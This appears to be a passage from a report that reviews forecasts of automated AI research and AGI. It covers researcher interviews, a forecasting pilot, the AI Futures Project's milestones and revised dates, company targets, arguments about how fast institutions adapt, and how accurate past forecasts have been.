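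Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually reasoned that it would amplify every other risk by making AI more capable sooner, or that laws and institutions wouldn't keep up. But the interviewers had defined the technology loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which AI was already doing by late 2026. A person could worry about where such systems would lead without expecting an intelligence explosion, and 16 of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

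Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said that their field had a history of grand promises, and that raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot. Some interviewees also pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies with investors to please have reason to exaggerate. The interviews can't separate these explanations, because the company staff had both better information and stronger incentives.

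Fifteen people, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that ideas would also be easy to generate, and that the main obstacle would be telling good ones from bad.

Some of the milestones the researchers named can now be checked. One company researcher's milestone was a time horizon of 40 hours, which then seemed about five doublings away. At a doubling every four months, that would take until about spring 2027. By February 2026 the best measured horizon was 12 hours, and METR's original tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers as a milestone. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold uplift, but only in informal polls, so it is hard to say whether AI has reached this milestone.

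Other milestones depend more on judgement. A PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to post-training and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Someone at a large technology company wanted models to get better at evaluating research ideas in fields they hadn't been trained on. These would be stronger evidence than another coding score, because in experiments AI has done worst at judgement.

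Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release. The main reasons given for withholding them were that selling such a model would help competitors and use up scarce compute. The main argument for release was that companies that need to raise billions every year have to show customers something.

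### The forecasting pilot of 2025

METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

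The unit of progress was effective compute, which counts gains from both more chips and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups were then asked to assume that AI already outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. So most of the disagreement was about whether AI would reach that level. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long problems, since many forecasters expected that by 2027 anyway.

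The doubling that METR has since estimated at Anthropic falls short of that, and it applies to one company and to well-specified tasks. But METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress in the field may already have been faster than in 2018 to 2024, so twice the newer pace could be more than twice the older one. The deadline is also close, since a two-year period ending before 2029 must start by the end of 2026. If progress ran at twice the old rate in 2027 and four times the old rate in 2028, those two years would contain six years' worth of progress and the event would have happened. On present evidence, 8% looks too low.

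The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would hinder such events however fast AI improved. The pilot had so few participants that replacing one or two could have changed the medians considerably, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

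### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. The group divides this route into milestones.

The first is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The last is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. TED-AI would be AGI under almost any labour-based definition that excludes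 physical work.

SAR falls slightly short of full automation. Suppose the best human team would make 100 units of progress a year without AI, AI would make 150 without people, and the two together would make 300. The AI passes the test, but a company that dismissed its researchers would lose half its progress.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

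The change was mainly due to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The group took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
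| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because all of these methods rely on evidence from the same company, much of it hidden or self-reported. The February date also depends on a doubtful inference. In the typical case that matches METR's estimate, AI's research judgement had already reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Direct tests of AI's judgement, such as the one with unpublished research questions, suggest that it had not.

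Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. His most important objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR measured the automation of AI research, and people who expect AGI to take decades often accept that this could happen soon. They doubt that it would quickly lead to AI that is good at everything else, for which data may be much harder to collect. METR's assessment is therefore not evidence against their view.

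He also thinks the reported uplifts are implausible. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The full uplift must be larger, because the comparison leaves out the help GPT-5.2 gives, but it would have to be much larger to reach seven times.

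Naam adds that, on OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI here, but it hasn't published data detailed enough to show it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is at least as worried about superintelligence as the forecasters are. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

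### Other forecasts and company targets

Several well-known people at AI companies also expect something dramatic before 2030, but they are not all talking about the same thing.

Clark, in *Import AI 455*, puts the chance of a frontier model autonomously training its own successor at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. He gives the earlier date a lower chance because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI has not yet shown. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

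Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in November 2026. Legg uses the term for an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether one that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity. Most people couldn't do that, so his definition is more demanding than Legg's, and the two forecasts may not conflict.

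OpenAI's dates are targets rather than forecasts, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors. Clark quotes the company's aim of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and its leaders have set March 2028 for a fully autonomous AI researcher. By October its agents could complete just under half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, though whether that qualifies them as interns is a matter of judgement.

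| Source | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI alone is worth more than the best human research team alone | Likely in 2027 |
| Clark | A frontier model trains its successor by itself | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | A fully autonomous AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
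| Legg | AI does what people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Clark and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree. An AI could train a successor without being worth more than the world's best researchers, so the event Clark forecasts should be easier to reach, yet he gives it a lower chance of happening in 2027 than the AI Futures Project gives its event. But he wrote months before METR's assessment and may have changed his mind since.

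### Capability and its effects

None of these forecasts gives a date for changes in hospitals, schools or offices. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt.

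Medicine is their main example. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight to test it on patients. If AI cuts discovery to a month, the drug still takes just over eight years to arrive. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe, for example by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. They criticise both defenders of existing institutions who treat the delay as final and people who assume that a superintelligence would easily remove such obstacles.

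The argument is strongest where somebody has to give permission or change how they work. It is weaker inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research almost at once. It is also weaker for some kinds of harm, because a criminal with a model that can break into computer networks doesn't have to wait for any institution to adapt. That may be one reason Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience to such harms the most neglected defence against AI risks.

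So SAR could arrive in 2027 and most workplaces could still look familiar in 2030. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt the capability forecasts, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks where success is easy to check and its abilities on open-ended work. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, which would give early warning if the gap began to close.

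### The forecasters' record

Very few forecasts about AGI have reached their target dates, so most of the evidence about forecasters' accuracy comes from easier questions. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where various measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
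|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

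Most of the survey's respondents had found it through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media, so they were not a random sample. They predicted benchmark results well but were much less accurate about effects in the world, overestimating some and underestimating others. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years before the AI authors' date for the same event. Those who expected this by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy on next year's benchmarks is little help in choosing between long-range forecasts.

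Forecasters have also been surprised by how much AI speeds up research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 and some co-authors' medians were in the early 2030s, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because the group had improved its model. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts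 publicly, but if a better model can move the date by several years with little new evidence, the next improvement could do the same. A forecast that SAR will arrive in a particular year therefore deserves less confidence than its authors express.

People who make predictions about AGI have different incentives. Company leaders gain investors and recruits if people believe AGI is close. Aguilera Briones observes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use a definition of AGI that suits their plans, which also gives them some say over when they can claim to have reached it. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and early dates make that more urgent, though a string of failed predictions would seriously harm it. Academics said in the interviews that they can gain respect by being sceptical.

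Many of the most alarmed forecasters also know each other well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community whose members read the same reports, and where METR's access to Anthropic is at the company's discretion. When ten of these people shorten their forecasts in the same week because of one heavily redacted report, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders try to find where the most influential models fail.

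It may still be unclear at the end of 2027 whether the boldest forecast was right, because SAR depends on a choice between having only AI researchers and having only human ones, which no company is likely to face. Clark's event is easier to check because the only question is whether a frontier model has trained its successor without human help, though outsiders would still need the company to tell them.
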